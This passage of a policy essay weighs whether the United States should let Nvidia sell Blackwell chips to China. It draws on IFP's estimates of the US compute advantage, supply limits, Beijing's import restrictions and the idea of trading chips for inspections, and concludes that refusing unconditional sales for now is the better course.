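Under the innovation account, racing requires secrecy, which undermines the openness that cooperation needs. The conflict is less obvious under the control account. Because of American export controls, some of China's chips now come from smugglers. Beijing would have trouble declaring those chips, and American inspectors would have trouble believing its total. Denying China chips therefore makes an agreement harder to verify, even if it makes China more willing to sign one. It also scatters the chips, which makes them harder for an attacker to find.

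### Whether to sell China last year's chip

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are now one generation behind its leading Rubin chips, and the H200, which Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China, is two generations behind, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that President Trump said in November he would allow Blackwell sales to China in "two years or three years", once newer chips had replaced them. The defence bill would prohibit those sales for at least 18 months.

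*Business opportunity or security threat?* (Myre, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute over selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling American chips to China makes it dependent on them and slows its own chipmakers. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls such sales "akin to selling rockets to the Soviet Union to win the moon race".

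The most detailed figures come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by IFP, an American think tank. IFP studied a proposed version of Blackwell with half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at the time, at about half the price. Halving the performance would have achieved little, because labs link thousands of chips together and a Chinese lab could buy twice as many. IFP estimated that matching an American training cluster would cost the Chinese lab only about 20% more.

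IFP then calculated how many times more new compute the United States would get than China in 2026 under various policies. The last two columns below show the delay for China that each ratio implies, assuming that training runs grow fivefold a year, each country's largest run is proportional to its new compute, and both countries use equally good methods.

| Policy | US advantage in new compute | Delay if methods stay the same | Delay if methods improve tenfold a year |
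|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31-fold | 26 months | 11 months |
| Ban, with smuggling | 11.7-fold | 18 months | 8 months |
| Sales at China's pre-2022 share of Nvidia's revenue | 4-fold | 10 months | 4 months |
| Heavier sales, with stockpiling | 2.4-fold | 7 months | 3 months |

Compared with the realistic starting point, a ban with smuggling, chip sales at the pre-2022 share would shorten the delay by about three months if methods improve tenfold a year, or about eight months if they don't improve at all. Three months is about twice the delay Anthropic has just imposed on itself. Selling the chips would therefore reduce the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety.

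These figures probably overstate the effect of selling Blackwell today, since Rubin has raised the standard for American labs. They also account only for compute, so the sale matters less if better methods can make up for much of a 4-fold gap. IFP's assumptions about Chinese production also look low. Replacing them with Epoch AI's more recent estimate for Huawei alone lowers the 31-fold advantage to about 22-fold, but the 4-fold advantage only to 3.8-fold.

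The answer also depends on several disputed facts, including whether chipmakers can expand supply to meet Chinese orders. If they can't, each chip for China takes memory and factory capacity from an American customer. The American advantage then falls from 4-fold to 3.3-fold, and in IFP's most extreme case China gets slightly more new compute than the United States. Rising rental prices for AI chips and Anthropic's unmet demand suggest that supply is tight now. Huang told senators in December that the best chips should go to American companies, but Nvidia had lobbied against a bill that would have given those companies first refusal.

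Huang's argument also depends on the sales slowing Huawei. IFP doubts they would, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes and is limited by factory capacity. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Chinese chips. IFP thought tighter limits on chipmaking equipment would slow Huawei more, and the defence bill includes a version of that policy.

The effect of allowing sales also depends on whether Beijing lets the chips in. Myre reports that by May the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, but Beijing has kept most of the H200s out. IFP had expected Chinese import limits to be short-lived because Chinese companies needed the compute. Blackwell is a better chip, so Beijing might let it in. If it didn't, permission to sell would neither reduce the US lead much nor make China dependent on Nvidia.

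Whether to sell Nvidia's chips to China also depends on timing. If superintelligence could arrive before China has competitive chips, perhaps around 2030, a few months of lead could be worth far more than the revenue from those sales. Sullivan and Feldman call this scenario World 1 and would refuse the sale. In World 7, where progress levels off and others can copy it easily, their framework gives little reason to forgo the revenue and the influence that might come with it.

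The last disputed fact is whether China would give anything in return for Blackwell chips. The United States can use the chips as a bargaining advantage only by offering to sell them on conditions. Offering them in exchange for inspections could make an agreement more attractive to China. Lawful, tracked chips would also be easier to count than smuggled ones, although China might reject tracking that only the United States could see. The United States would have to deliver the chips in stages, because it couldn't take them back if China broke the deal.

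On present evidence, an unconditional sale depends on too many uncertain conditions. For it to turn out well, chip supply would have to loosen, Beijing would have to let the chips in, and Huawei would have to lose business it cares about. Refusing for now costs Nvidia revenue and may strengthen China's wish for independence, but Washington can reverse that decision later. The 18-month ban in the defence bill would fit this approach best if Congress let the president lift it as part of an agreement.
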